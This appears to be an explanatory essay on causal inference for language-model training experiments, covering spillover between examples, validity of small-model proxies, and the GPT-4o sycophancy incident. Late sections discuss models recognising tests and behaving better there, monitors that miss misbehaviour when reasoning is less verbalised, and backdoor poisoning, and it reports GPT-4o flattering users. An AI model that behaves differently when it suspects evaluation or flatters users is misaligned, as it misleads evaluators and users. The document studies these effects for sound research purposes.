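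This assumption is the easiest of the three to defend, because the researchers know the rule that assigned the treatment. However, the estimated effect applies only near the cutoff. Lesci and colleagues suggest that it may extend further, because log-probabilities barely change with rank inside the window. But every string ranked far above the cutoff has its own token, so we can't tell from the data how well the model would predict "hello" without one. The effect may well be smaller for common strings. The estimated jump was smaller with a vocabulary of 8,000 than with one of 32,000, and strings near the cutoff are more common with the smaller vocabulary.

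### Why these designs do not reach honesty

Each design works because the outcome is measured on the same item that received the treatment. Honesty data does not meet this condition, because the rate of flattering answers is a single number for the whole finished model.

A developer could apply difference-in-differences to the honesty examples themselves, but this would only measure how much better the model predicts the replies it trained on. A model could memorise every reply and still flatter users who ask something new. Similarly, in *Hubble*, models that had trained on some questions from a benchmark did better on those questions, but on most benchmarks they did no better on the rest. On WinoGrande, a test of common sense, they did worse on questions they had not seen.

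It is just as much of a problem if honesty data does make a model more honest in general, because the replies to held-out questions then improve too. Difference-in-differences subtracts any improvement in the held-out group, so it would remove the effect that the developer hoped to find.

Using larger units helps a little. For example, a developer could pick 50 of 100 topics at random, add honesty data on those topics only, and measure flattering answers separately for each topic.

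| Topics | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With honesty data | 20% | 8% | −12 points |
| Without honesty data | 20% | 14% | −6 points |

Because the topics were chosen at random, the 6-point difference between the two changes is a fair estimate of the extra benefit of covering a topic directly. The other 6 points are common to both groups, and could come from honesty spreading from the covered topics to the rest or from more training of any kind. The developer can't tell which from this run alone, and would need a second run without the honesty data to find out.

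## Interference between training examples and between models

In the 100-topic experiment, flattering answers fell by 12 points on topics with honesty data and by 6 on topics without it. Suppose the developer trains a second model with no honesty data, and its rate of flattering answers ends at 18% on every topic. In the first run, the topics without honesty data ended at 14%, so leaving aside chance differences between the runs, the honesty data on other topics must have lowered their rate by 4 points. This is interference, in which the treatment of one unit changes the outcome of another. All examples in a run update the same weights, so König and colleagues consider the no-interference assumption strained in any single-run design.

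### Direct, spillover and total effects

Let Yᵢ(wᵢ, w₋ᵢ) be the outcome of unit i when it gets treatment wᵢ and the other units get the list of treatments w₋ᵢ. Let **0** be the list in which all the others go without. Then

- the direct effect is Yᵢ(1, w₋ᵢ) − Yᵢ(0, w₋ᵢ)
- the spillover effect is Yᵢ(0, w₋ᵢ) − Yᵢ(0, **0**)
- the total effect is Yᵢ(1, w₋ᵢ) − Yᵢ(0, **0**), which is the sum of the other two.

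In the topic experiment, the average direct effect is 8 − 14 = −6 points, the spillover is 14 − 18 = −4, and the total is −10. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) cites Hudgens and Halloran's 2008 definitions, which also include an overall effect, the average change across all units, treated or not. With half of the topics covered, the overall effect is 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × (−4) = −7. A developer deciding whether to use the honesty data needs this figure, but comparing topics within the first run gives only the direct effect of −6.

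Interference also changes the meaning of a difference-in-differences estimate. In the earlier example, the average log-probability of a batch rose by 10 and that of held-out text by 4, so the estimate was 6. If training on the batch caused 1 of the held-out text's 4 points, the held-out text would have gained only 3 without that training, and under parallel trends the batch would also have gained 3.

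| Final log-probability | Trained on the batch | Batch left out | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | −110 | −117 | 7 |
| Held-out text | −117 | −118 | 1 |

Leaving the batch out would have lowered the score on its texts by 7, but the estimator gives 6 because it subtracts the spillover together with the general improvement. If the batch contains 1,000 texts that contribute equally, each one adds only 0.001 to the held-out score. The estimate of 6 is therefore almost right for the effect of training on one typical text when the model trains on the rest anyway, but it is 1 too low for a developer considering dropping the whole batch.

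Spillover can also be harmful, as in the drop in accuracy on unseen WinoGrande questions. Wei and colleagues found the lowest accuracy on questions nearly identical to a memorised one. Suppose accuracy starts at 60% on all questions, then rises to 90% on memorised ones and falls to 57% on unseen ones. The difference within the run is 33 points, but the total effect is 30.

Random assignment does not remove interference. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects* credits Sobel (2006) with showing that a difference in means then mixes direct and spillover effects, even in a randomised experiment. A more favourable result comes from Even, Berenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks*. If a separate coin toss decides whether each example enters the training set, the difference in means estimates

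E[Yᵢ(1, W₋ᵢ) − Yᵢ(0, W₋ᵢ)],

the direct effect averaged over the random treatments of the other examples. This has a clear meaning, although it doesn't tell a developer what would happen if all the examples were left out.

The remaining difficulty is precision. All the outcomes come from one model, so their errors may not average out. Even and colleagues prove that, for an outcome based on the loss and scaled from 0 to 1, the error with n examples is at most of the order of

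1/√n + α√n + β√n.

Here α bounds how much replacing one training example can change the expected loss on new text, and β bounds how much it can change the loss on any other training example. With 10,000 examples, the first term, the ordinary sampling error, is 0.01. The second term is negligible (0.0001) if α is one in a million, but it is 0.1, ten times the sampling error, if α is one in a thousand. Even and colleagues argue that β is small for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly. A language model trained on most of its text only once doesn't fit it that closely, so a researcher would need another argument that β is small.

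### Ten experiments in one run

If spillover is small enough, many researchers can share the cost of one training run. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten experiments while training an OLMo-2 model with 1.5 billion weights on 210 billion tokens. Training took 15 days on one machine with eight GPUs. Together the experiments changed 3.7 billion tokens, or 1.8% of the text. The control was an existing model with the same initial weights and, apart from the experiments, the same data in the same order. They also trained versions with 179 million, 546 million and 2.7 billion weights.

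Some of the experiments were new, and five repeated earlier studies.

| Experiment | Change to the training text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional facts (new) | A program adjusted how often the facts appeared | The model answered 25% of questions about them correctly |
| School maths (new) | Synthetic problems replaced 0.09% of the text | Accuracy rose, even on problems slightly longer than those in training |
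| Leaked test questions (repeat) | Questions appeared with their answers | Accuracy rose by about 1 point with 4 copies and 19 points with 144 |
| Word-for-word recall (repeat) | Exact copies of certain passages never appeared | The model still completed 74.4% of them word for word |
| Privacy markers (repeat) | Conversations ended in a secret string | Strings of rare tokens were the easiest to detect |

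The other two repeats were about how fast a model forgets a batch and about poisoning, in which inserted text teaches a model to misbehave when a trigger phrase appears. Bordt and Pawelczyk report that all five repeats succeeded. For two of the ten experiments, they inserted the text but gave no results.

The repeats are encouraging but only weak evidence that the experiments were independent. Bordt and Pawelczyk aimed to reproduce the earlier findings, not the exact numbers, and the original studies used other models. If the other nine experiments had reduced the effect of leaked questions by a fifth, accuracy would still have risen with the number of copies, and the repeat would have counted as a success. The gains from leaked questions were smaller than in the earlier study. Bordt and Pawelczyk attribute this to forgetting, which is plausible, but a modest negative spillover would also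 produce smaller gains.

The experiment on fictional facts is vulnerable in another way, because every 1,000 steps the program measured the model's performance on the facts and changed how often they would appear. If another experiment had made the facts easier to learn, the program would have inserted fewer copies. The spillover would then have shown up in the number of copies, and the model's final performance on the facts might have hardly changed.

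The experiments did little damage to the model's general performance. On 10,000 questions that were not part of any experiment, the model scored 55.15%, compared with 55.51% for the control, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Testing for dependence before training

Bordt and Pawelczyk call experiments independent if the outcome of each one has the same distribution whichever of the others the run includes. For ten experiments, the other nine can be present or absent in 512 combinations, so nobody can check the definition directly. Their test approximates it with short extra training runs:

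1. Take a saved checkpoint, in this case the OLMo-2 model after 210 billion tokens.
2. Train it for another 100 steps, or about 210 million tokens, with the data of one experiment making up about 1% of the text.
3. Measure the outcomes of all the experiments, and subtract the values without any experimental data.
4. Repeat this from the same checkpoint for each of the other experiments. The results form a table with one row per dataset and one column per outcome.
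5. Do it once more with the data of all the experiments together.

The diagonal of the table shows each dataset's effect on its own outcome, and the other cells show spillovers onto other datasets' outcomes. To see how much scores vary naturally, Bordt and Pawelczyk also trained the model for 2,000 steps without any experiment and scored it every 100 steps.

They first tried the test on ten public benchmarks, where they expected dependence. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points, and many other effects were also large. They found no significant spillover for the experiments themselves. For example, the maths data raised maths accuracy by 45.4 points but left the other outcomes essentially unchanged. They reached the same conclusion with a much later checkpoint and with models of 7 and 13 billion weights.

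The benchmark results show that the test can detect dependence, but it would miss a spillover smaller than the natural variation, and some maths scores drifted by about a point without any intervention. It could also miss a spillover that builds up slowly, because each short run contained about 2 million tokens of experimental data, whereas the full run contained 180 million tokens of maths alone, spread over 100,000 steps.

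Most of the table also measures the wrong combination. Each single-dataset run shows how dataset j changes outcome i when dataset i is absent, but the definition concerns outcome i when dataset i is present. Only the final run, which includes every dataset, covers that case, and interactions in that run could cancel each other out. Finally, the test could not assess the experiment on word-for-word recall, because that experiment depends on text being absent throughout training, and removing the text for 100 steps has no noticeable effect.

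Wei and colleagues checked for interference more directly by training three more models with 1 billion weights. Each model's training data included only one kind of inserted text, such as test questions, and each model behaved like the main model on that kind. This check covers a full training run, unlike the short test. But it compares whole categories, so it could not have detected interference between two test questions, and the inserted texts made up only 0.08% of the data.

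### Guessing which examples a model trained on

Privacy researchers face the same problem when they audit a training method. A method satisfies differential privacy at level ε if changing one training example can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. An auditor gives each of a set of marked examples, called canaries, an even chance of being included in the training data, then tries to guess from the model which ones were included. If ε = 2, the auditor's expected accuracy is at most e²/(1 + e²), or 88%. If the auditor does better than a claimed ε allows, the claim is false. The traditional audit needs hundreds or thousands of training runs, while a one-run audit includes or excludes many canaries at once.

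Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025) show in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* that a one-run audit can badly underestimate the privacy leak. In their extreme example, an algorithm takes a list of zeros and ones and outputs only whether the number of ones is odd. Anyone who knows every entry but one can work out the missing entry with certainty, so the algorithm offers no privacy. But an auditor who knows none of the entries can do no better than guess at random. According to *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025), a one-run audit is possible only if the method has at least as many independent sources of privacy noise as there are canaries.

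Keinan and colleagues also audited a standard private training method in a simplified setting with 1,000 weights. The true ε was 2, but the audit could establish only that ε was at least 0.49 when each canary affected its own weight, and at least 0.62 when eight canaries shared each weight. Interference can't explain why the first bound was so far below 2, since no two canaries shared a weight. Even without interference, some canaries leave little trace, and a single run may not produce a revealing result. Sharing weights gave the auditor more chances to make a confident guess, but beyond a certain number of canaries per weight, interference outweighed this benefit.

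Their remedy is to tell the auditor the correct answer after each guess about a canary, so that the auditor can account for that canary's effect when guessing the next. In a one-step version of the experiment, the ordinary audit got worse with more than five canaries per weight, while the new one kept improving.

Choosing canaries that barely affect one another also helps one-run audits. In *Detectability without Interference*, Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026) measured how much a canary's effect on its own score varies with which other canaries are included. For an image classifier with 1,000 canaries, they reduced this variation about tenfold by making the canaries less alike inside the network. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the auditor then detected 31% of the included canaries, up from 11%. One-run audits still detect less than audits with many runs.

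Their measure misses some spillovers. If the other canaries raise a canary's score by 1 whether or not the model trains on that canary, the effect of including it stays the same, so the measure is zero. The log-probability example has this kind of spillover, which increases the total effect without changing the direct effect.

### When training generalises widely

The experiments that seem independent are narrow. Each one inserts facts about invented people or places, or a trigger phrase that appears nowhere else, and measures behaviour closely tied to the inserted text. Bordt and Pawelczyk warn against combining experiments that target similar behaviour or change a large share of the data.

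The effect of fine-tuning for a general trait is much less likely to be independent of other treatments. Models fine-tuned on insecure code also became misaligned on unrelated subjects, and developers hope that training on honesty data will have similarly broad effects.

Suppose a developer adds honesty data and politeness data to the same training run. The model would give flattering answers 20% of the time with neither dataset, 14% with honesty data alone, 24% with politeness data alone and 21% with both. If the developer compared the run with both to the run with neither and attributed the difference to the honesty data, they would conclude that it raised the rate by 1 point. But the honesty data lowers the rate by 6 points without the politeness data and by 3 points with it. Measuring both effects requires a run with each of the four combinations.

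A dependence test at a 1% share could wrongly suggest that such data has little spillover at larger shares. In Dubiński and colleagues' mixtures, insecure code hardly affected GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions until it made up more than 90% of the data. A test at 1% would probably have found no spillover, even though training on the code alone has a large spillover effect. The result also suggests that researchers can safely include small amounts of such data in a shared run, provided they also check for effects that appear only with particular prompts.

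### When one model learns from another

Released models can also interfere with one another. Many developers train on text generated by another company's model, so a change to that model can alter theirs. König and colleagues illustrate the general problem with Muon, a training algorithm. A regression across models assumes that one developer's use of Muon does not affect how any other developer's model would perform, with or without Muon.

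Suppose a new method raises the scores of the models that use it by 10 points, and half of the models without it gain 6 points by training on answers from models that have it. The average of the untreated group then rises by 3 points, so the regression estimates an effect of 7 points instead of 10. Conversely, if the developers who adopt the method learn from one another's models, the regression overstates what a developer would gain as the only adopter.

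Learning from other models can also distort estimates of algorithmic progress. A small model may do well because it trained on answers from a much larger one. Later models have more predecessors to learn from, so a regression that includes only each model's own training compute will attribute the resulting gains to better methods.

The size of these biases is unknown. König and colleagues define the problem but do not measure it. The earlier results on DeepSeek-R1's answers and on subliminal learning confirm only that one model can strongly affect another. Using such results to correct a regression would require knowing which models generated each developer's training data, and developers often do not disclose even their overall data mix.

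Analysts also need to distinguish interference from similarity. *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020) stresses that outcomes can be correlated without any spillover. Two models trained on the same web pages may make the same mistakes, but changing one would not change the other. Clustering standard errors by model family accounts for similarity within a family, but it does not correct the bias from spillover or account for links between companies.

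Interference can arise within a single company. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a trial that changed recommendations for 10% of a platform's users. Signals from those users could update parts of the model that served everyone, which would shift the control group's recommendations in the same direction. *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models* (2023) argues that most online experiments comparing machine learning models violate the no-interference assumption. A company that tests two chatbots on different users and then trains both on all the conversations would create the same problem.

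### Clusters, exposure and shared weights

Economists usually deal with interference by restricting where it can occur. According to *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025), most approaches limit spillover to certain groups or neighbours, then summarise the treatments within that group or neighbourhood in an exposure mapping. For example, a person's outcome might depend only on their own treatment and the share of their friends who are treated. For experiments on a social network, the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) suggests treating whole clusters of users who have few links outside their cluster.

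Even and colleagues point out that such methods were developed for known and sparse links, while training links every example to every other in ways that nobody observes. Strictly, only the whole training run forms a cluster with no outside links, so avoiding interference between clusters entirely would require randomised retraining. Topics or datasets can serve as approximate clusters if a dependence test finds little spillover between them.

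One can also measure the spillover on untreated units and subtract it. In an example from *Local Interference* (2025), units 1 and 2 are treated, unit 3 is not, and unit 2's treatment has the same spillover β on the other two. If the direct effect is α, unit 1's outcome is α + β and unit 3's is β, so subtracting gives α. But if unit 1's treatment also has a spillover δ on unit 3, subtracting gives α − δ. When units share weights, every treated example may affect the untreated ones, so δ is rarely exactly zero. It is tiny for a single text but not for a whole batch, which is why the log-probability estimate was almost right for one text and 1 point too low for the batch.

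An exposure mapping runs into a further problem. Suppose that

Yᵢ = a + τwᵢ + γhᵢ + δm + error,

where hᵢ is the amount of treated data similar to example i, and m is the treated share of the whole run. An analyst can estimate τ and γ from one run if examples differ in how much similar data was treated. But m is the same for every example in the run, so no single run can separate δm from the baseline a. This term represents spillover that reaches everything equally, such as a general increase in honesty.

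The solution is to vary the treated share between runs. In the topic experiment, covering half of the topics lowered the rate on the other half by 4 points. If the spillover is proportional to the share covered, covering every topic would double the spillover to 8 points, and the total effect would be −14 points. A third run with full coverage could test that assumption.

Estimating the spillover takes many more training runs than estimating the direct effect. The direct effect of −6 comes from a comparison within one model, so most of the chance variation between runs cancels out. The spillover of −4 comes from a comparison between models. If the rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, detecting a spillover of that size with 80% power takes about nine runs with the honesty data and nine without.

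## Carrying an estimate over to the deployed model

A randomised experiment can give an unbiased estimate of a different effect from the one the developer wants to know. Suppose a developer wants to know how including honesty data in pretraining would affect a large model, but only has the budget to fine-tune a small model on that data and score it on a short test. The experiment then uses a different model, treatment and outcome from those the developer is interested in, and more runs would not correct for these differences.

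### Four kinds of validity

König and colleagues sort the ways an estimate can mislead into four kinds, which they take from the social sciences.

| Validity | Question | How the honesty experiment could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Is the estimate close to what unlimited runs would give? | The developer trained only two models |
| Internal | Does the comparison measure a causal effect? | The treated runs also had a lower learning rate |
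| External | Does the effect hold for the recipe of interest? | The large model responds differently from the small one |
| Construct | Are the treatment and outcome the ones in the question? | Fine-tuning works differently from pretraining |

Their definitions also split the total error into four parts. Let β̂ be the estimate and β its value with unlimited runs. Write a, y and ψ for the treatment, outcome and recipe of interest, and a′, y′ and ψ′ for the substitutes. Then

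β̂ − τ(a, y; ψ) = [β̂ − β] + [β − τ(a′, y′; ψ′)] + [τ(a′, y′; ψ′) − τ(a′, y′; ψ)] + [τ(a′, y′; ψ) − τ(a, y; ψ)],

with the statistical, internal, external and construct errors in that order. Suppose the experiment gives −9 points and the effect of interest is −3. The error of −6 might consist of −1 from chance, 0 from confounding, −2 from the size of the model and −3 from the substitute treatment and test. Training more small models would remove only the −1.

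König and colleagues argue that every way of saving compute adds an assumption. Researchers who experiment on a small model must assume that the effect carries over to the large one. If they substitute a treatment or outcome that takes less compute, they must assume that the effect is the same as with the original. Studies of released models avoid these substitutions but usually require assuming that nothing confounds the comparison, and designs within a single run require assuming that the units don't interfere with one another. Because the argument is based on what each design leaves out, it doesn't show how badly an assumption fails in a particular case. A developer would need experiments at both scales, or with both the original and substitute treatments, to measure that.

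### When an average describes no recipe

An effect is heterogeneous when it differs between units or recipes. Suppose a dataset raises a truthfulness score by 6 points under half of all recipes and lowers it by 2 points under the other half. The average effect is

0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−2) = +2 points.

No recipe gains 2 points, and half of them lose. If three-quarters were of the losing kind, the average would be zero.

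More data makes the average more precise, but no more useful for predicting the effect in the next model. With 20 recipes of each kind and no other source of error, the 95% confidence interval for the average runs from about 0.8 to 3.2 points, which excludes both +6 and −2. The interval describes uncertainty about the average, and a developer could easily misread it as the range of effects to expect in the next model.

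The remedy is to estimate the effect separately for recipes with different features. If the dataset helps at low learning rates and harms at high ones, the developer needs an estimate for each range and the learning rate of their own model. But each separate estimate uses only part of the data. König and colleagues point out that pooling many model families improves statistical validity but can damage external validity, because it averages over differences between families.

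### Smaller models for larger ones

Model size is one feature that can alter the effect of a training change. For example, a test score might rise by 5 points with every tenfold increase in compute. A new dataset might add 6 points at the smallest scale but reduce that rise to 3 points.

| Compute, relative to the smallest model | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the dataset | +6 | +4 | +2 | 0 | −2 |

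A developer who tested only the smallest model would adopt a dataset that harms the largest. One who tested the two smallest and extended the straight line through their estimates would correctly predict −2 for the largest, but could not be confident in the prediction. If each of the two estimates has a standard error of 1 point, the prediction has a standard error of 5, because it equals four times the second estimate minus three times the first.

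Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, tested how well results from small models predict which dataset will give the better large model. They trained 1,050 models with up to 1 billion weights, covering 25 datasets, 14 sizes and three seeds. For each of the 300 pairs of datasets, they checked whether the one that gave the better small model also gave the better large one, judged by average accuracy on ten tests. Using models with 150 million weights, which take roughly 2% of the compute of the large ones, the prediction was correct about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

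Some of the mistakes probably matter little. For some datasets, the accuracy of the largest models varied between seeds with a standard deviation of up to 2 points. At that level of variation, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, so even the large-model results may put two nearly equal datasets in the wrong order. But the true order of two datasets can also reverse as models grow. Magnusson and colleagues often saw the trends for different datasets cross, though they could not easily tell these crossings from noise. They also tried eight ways of fitting a trend through several small sizes, and none gave better decisions for the same compute than comparing datasets at a single size, perhaps partly because extrapolation adds error.

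Reliability also depended on the test. Small models with a hundred-thousandth of the compute gave useful predictions for ARC-Easy, but for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, almost no runs below full size did. For two programming tests, the accuracy of small models was almost useless as a predictor because the problems were too hard for them. But the probability they gave to the correct answer correctly predicted, about 80% of the time, which dataset would give the large model higher accuracy. A proxy outcome can therefore be a better predictor than the real one at small scale. Using probability did not help with two maths tests unless the researchers also judged the large models by it, which changes the outcome being predicted.

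Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, object that *DataDecide* and most similar studies use the same training settings for every dataset, whereas a company would tune the settings to the dataset it chose. In the terms used earlier for a developer's log, the learning rate is a mediator here, so holding it fixed removes part of the effect that the company will see.

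To show that this matters, they trained models of the same size, 125 million weights, on a public dataset called DCLM and on a version of it with stricter removal of repeated text. The original dataset gave the better model at one common learning rate, but at a slightly higher rate the stricter version did better in both loss and average accuracy on five tests.

A single training step shows how such a reversal can happen. With learning rate η, the step changes the loss on held-out text by approximately

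−ηg + (η²/2)h,

where g measures how well the step's direction agrees with the one that would lower that loss, and h measures how sharply the loss curves along the way. Take one dataset with g = 3 and h = 10, and another with g = 2 and h = 2. At η = 0.1, the first lowers the loss by 0.25 and the second by 0.19. At η = 0.5, the figures are 0.25 and 0.75, so the order has reversed.

When η is tiny, the term with h hardly matters. Wang and colleagues therefore propose training the small models with a learning rate of about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶, at least ten times lower than usual. They compared 23 datasets, tuning the larger models' settings separately for each one. With ordinary learning rates, the rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75. With the lower rates, it was above 0.92 for all three types of small model they tried. They also proved that the ranking is preserved for sufficiently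 wide networks of a much simpler kind, in which only the last layer is trained.

The remedy takes little compute and brings a large improvement, but it solves a narrower problem than the developer's. The larger models had at most 1 billion weights and passed through their data only once. As with influence functions, a high rank correlation doesn't show how large an effect is, so the developer still wouldn't know whether either of two honesty datasets is worth using. A model trained at a tiny learning rate also learns slowly, so it may never become capable enough to flatter anyone convincingly. The method suits outcomes such as loss, which can be measured even in a poor model.

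### What extrapolates well

However, developers routinely use small runs to plan very large ones, and the plans often work. The best evidence concerns pretraining loss, which tends to fall along a smooth curve as models and datasets grow. Researchers can therefore fit the curve at small scale and extend it, and several teams have done so successfully. König and colleagues cite 2024 work by Bi and others at the Chinese company DeepSeek, who accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion weights from models that used a thousandth of the compute.

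Some training choices also carry over. *αTransfer* (2026) lists several examples. One is a method for transferring learning rates from small models to large ones. In another, researchers used a model with 280 million weights to choose the data mix for one with 8 billion. The paper also cites Khaddaj and others, who found that training data influences models of different sizes in consistent ways. *αTransfer* itself reports that when developers combine the weights of several models, the best proportions for small models also work for larger ones in the same family.

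This evidence supports extrapolating an effect on loss within one family of recipes, after checking it at a few sizes. It gives weaker support for extrapolating the effect of new data on behaviour, for three reasons. The first is that a level is easier to predict than a difference. If a curve predicts the loss to within 0.02 and the dataset changes it by 0.01, someone relying on this accurate forecast may still choose the wrong dataset, unless the errors with and without the dataset largely cancel. Magnusson and colleagues built their collection of models partly because earlier work had reported prediction errors without showing whether they were small enough for researchers to choose correctly.

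Changing the data can also change the curve. König and colleagues cite several studies in which a scaling law held only while the composition of the pretraining data stayed the same, so a developer who adds honesty data needs new small runs to fit a new curve. Researchers have also fitted scaling laws to benchmark scores, with mixed success. Finally, some behaviours appear only above a certain size. A model too small to infer a user's beliefs can't tailor its answers to them, so honesty data would have nothing to correct. An estimated effect of zero in such a model is weak evidence about the effect in a larger one.

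Small runs alone cannot show whether an extrapolation to a larger model will hold, because none of them measures the effect at that scale. A developer has to check the extrapolation against at least one larger run, which can be a past one. If small experiments correctly predicted how the last ten changes to the data affected larger models, the developer has good reason to trust them on a similar eleventh.

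### Fine-tuning for pretraining

Repeating a large model's pretraining without certain documents is rarely affordable, so researchers often fine-tune a finished model on those documents instead. This keeps the model at its full size but changes the treatment. König and colleagues give the example of privacy research, where many studies try to find out how much private text a model memorises in pretraining. These studies fine-tune the model on a small set of texts for several epochs, or complete passes through the data, and then try to extract those texts.

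This overstates memorisation for two reasons. A model typically sees a text once in pretraining but repeatedly in multi-epoch fine-tuning, and each repeat strengthens the memory. Fine-tuning also comes last, so the model has no time to forget the texts, whereas the Pythia and *Hubble* models forgot texts from early in pretraining.

Suppose one pass over a text raises its log-probability by 6, and this fades to 1 after enough training on other text. If the effects of repeated passes add up and have no time to fade, five epochs of fine-tuning will raise it by 30. A researcher who took 30 as the effect of pretraining would overstate it thirtyfold. König and colleagues warn that such an overestimate could lead a developer to accept a worse model in exchange for unneeded privacy protection.

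The fine-tuning estimate is correct when five epochs of fine-tuning is the real treatment, for example when a hospital trains a model that way on its own patients' records. It can also be useful as a pessimistic estimate, because a model that can't reproduce a text even after five recent passes is unlikely to do so after a single early one.

For honesty data, the direction of the error is less clear. Fine-tuning might have a larger effect because it comes last, or a smaller one because it changes only how the model answers and leaves other habits from pretraining in place. A researcher could compare both treatments on small models, but would then have to assume that the ratio between their effects is the same in large ones.

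### Test scores for deployed behaviour

Developers also use outcomes that are easier to measure, and some, for example, estimate a benchmark score from a small subset of the questions. König and colleagues cite work showing that these estimates fail for the strongest models, which developers most want to compare. The problem is more serious when a model detects that it is being tested, because training may then change how it behaves in tests without changing how it behaves with users.

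Let r be the share of test cases in which a model recognises the test, b₁ its rate of bad behaviour in those cases, and b₀ its rate in the rest. The test then measures

r·b₁ + (1 − r)·b₀.

Suppose a model misbehaves 20% of the time when it doesn't recognise a test and 4% when it does. It recognises 10% of tests before a round of training and 50% afterwards, and nothing else changes.

| | Before | After | Measured effect |
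|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 18.4% | 12% | −6.4 points |
| Deployment, if it never suspects a test | 20% | 20% | 0 |

The −6.4 is a causal effect of the training on the test score, and a randomised experiment would estimate it correctly. Recognition mediates this effect, but it doesn't operate in deployment. The bias can also be in the opposite direction, because a model that thinks its surroundings are fake may be more careless than it would be if it thought they were real.

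The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has studied what lets a model recognise a test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models from Anthropic and OpenAI act as research assistants inside a simulated AI company, and found no attempts to sabotage safety research. They also checked whether the models could tell these simulations from records of the institute's own staff using a coding assistant.

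Their analysis separates clues in the environment, such as unrealistic replies from a simulated tool, from clues in the task itself. When the simulation contained ordinary coding tasks, the models picked it out at close to chance, with the best succeeding 62% of the time. They recognised the sabotage tests much more reliably, often because the tasks were unusually sensitive, which more realistic tools would not change.

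Souly and colleagues argue that clues in the task need not invalidate a test. If real requests of the same kind would make the model equally suspicious, r is the same in deployment as in the test, and the measured rate is still right. This is correct, but developers have to test the model on the tasks it will meet in deployment, in the same proportions. The argument also doesn't cover a model that misbehaves only when it is confident it won't be caught, which the institute says its tests could miss.

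The problem is more evident in recent models. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Sonnet 5 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of alignment, but mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, describes a similar pattern. OpenAI replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff with the new model and its predecessor. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for the new model and 73 times for the old one, a fall of 53%. The new model's reasoning showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for the old one.

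Stated recognition of being tested probably explains little of that fall. Even if no recognised task had serious flags, and recognised tasks were otherwise typical, the increase in their share from 2.8% to 9.6% would reduce flags by only about 7%. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model had mentioned a test, the fall was still about 57%. Excluding tasks based on something that happened after the treatment may leave an atypical set, but the comparison provides no evidence that stated recognition produced the result.

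Unstated recognition is harder to rule out. Anthropic says of another model, Mythos 5, that its awareness of being tested is "not always verbalized". The news site Transformer notes that the new OpenAI model puts less of its reasoning into words than its predecessors, so the true rate of recognition may be higher than the measured one. This affects the flags too, because the monitor judged misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that the new model's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information. In a hypothetical case where the monitor caught 80% of serious misbehaviour in the old model but only 40% in the new one, flags would halve with no change in behaviour. OpenAI's other tests also point to a real improvement, but the outside evaluator Apollo Research found stated recognition in 41% to 51% of its own samples from the new model and concluded that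 low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way.

OpenAI suggests treating tests that a model recognises much like questions it has already seen in training. Developers can also vary how recognisable a test is. Souly and colleagues did this by improving an existing simulation tool, and one model judged the new version less test-like than the old in 74% of comparisons. A developer could run both versions on models trained with and without honesty data. If the data lowers the rate of flattering answers by 6 points in the old version but by 1 point in the new one, most of the apparent benefit depends on recognising the test. If the rate falls by 6 points in both, recognition is a less likely explanation, unless the models still recognise the new version as a test.

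## Attributing a deployed model's changed behaviour to one update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Within two days the company could see that the new version was too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Several changes might have caused this behaviour, so OpenAI had to infer the cause from the outcome, whereas an experimenter chooses a treatment and then measures the outcome.

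### OpenAI's two explanations

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much weight on short-term feedback from users. A longer one published later the same week, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), names several changes that went into the update together. They were meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of each user and fresher data, among other things. One was a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

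According to the longer account, developers at OpenAI often try out many small adjustments separately, combine them into one model and then evaluate that model. For this update, the combined model generally scored well on fixed sets of test prompts, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no test required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version.

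The claim that the update as a whole made GPT-4o more sycophantic is easy to check, because OpenAI has both versions and can give them the same prompts. There is much less evidence for the claims about individual changes. Neither account gives a rate of sycophancy for either version or reports retraining the model without the thumbs data. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the thumbs data is a plausible cause, but its effect wasn't measured. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Restoring the old version doesn't separate the causes either, because it removed every change at once and came a day after the new instructions.

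### What an A/B test identifies

An A/B test assigns users at random to the old version (V = 0) or the new one (V = 1). Chance decides who gets which, so

E[Y | V = 1] − E[Y | V = 0]

is the average effect on users of getting the new version instead of the old. A company deciding whether to release the new version needs exactly this figure.

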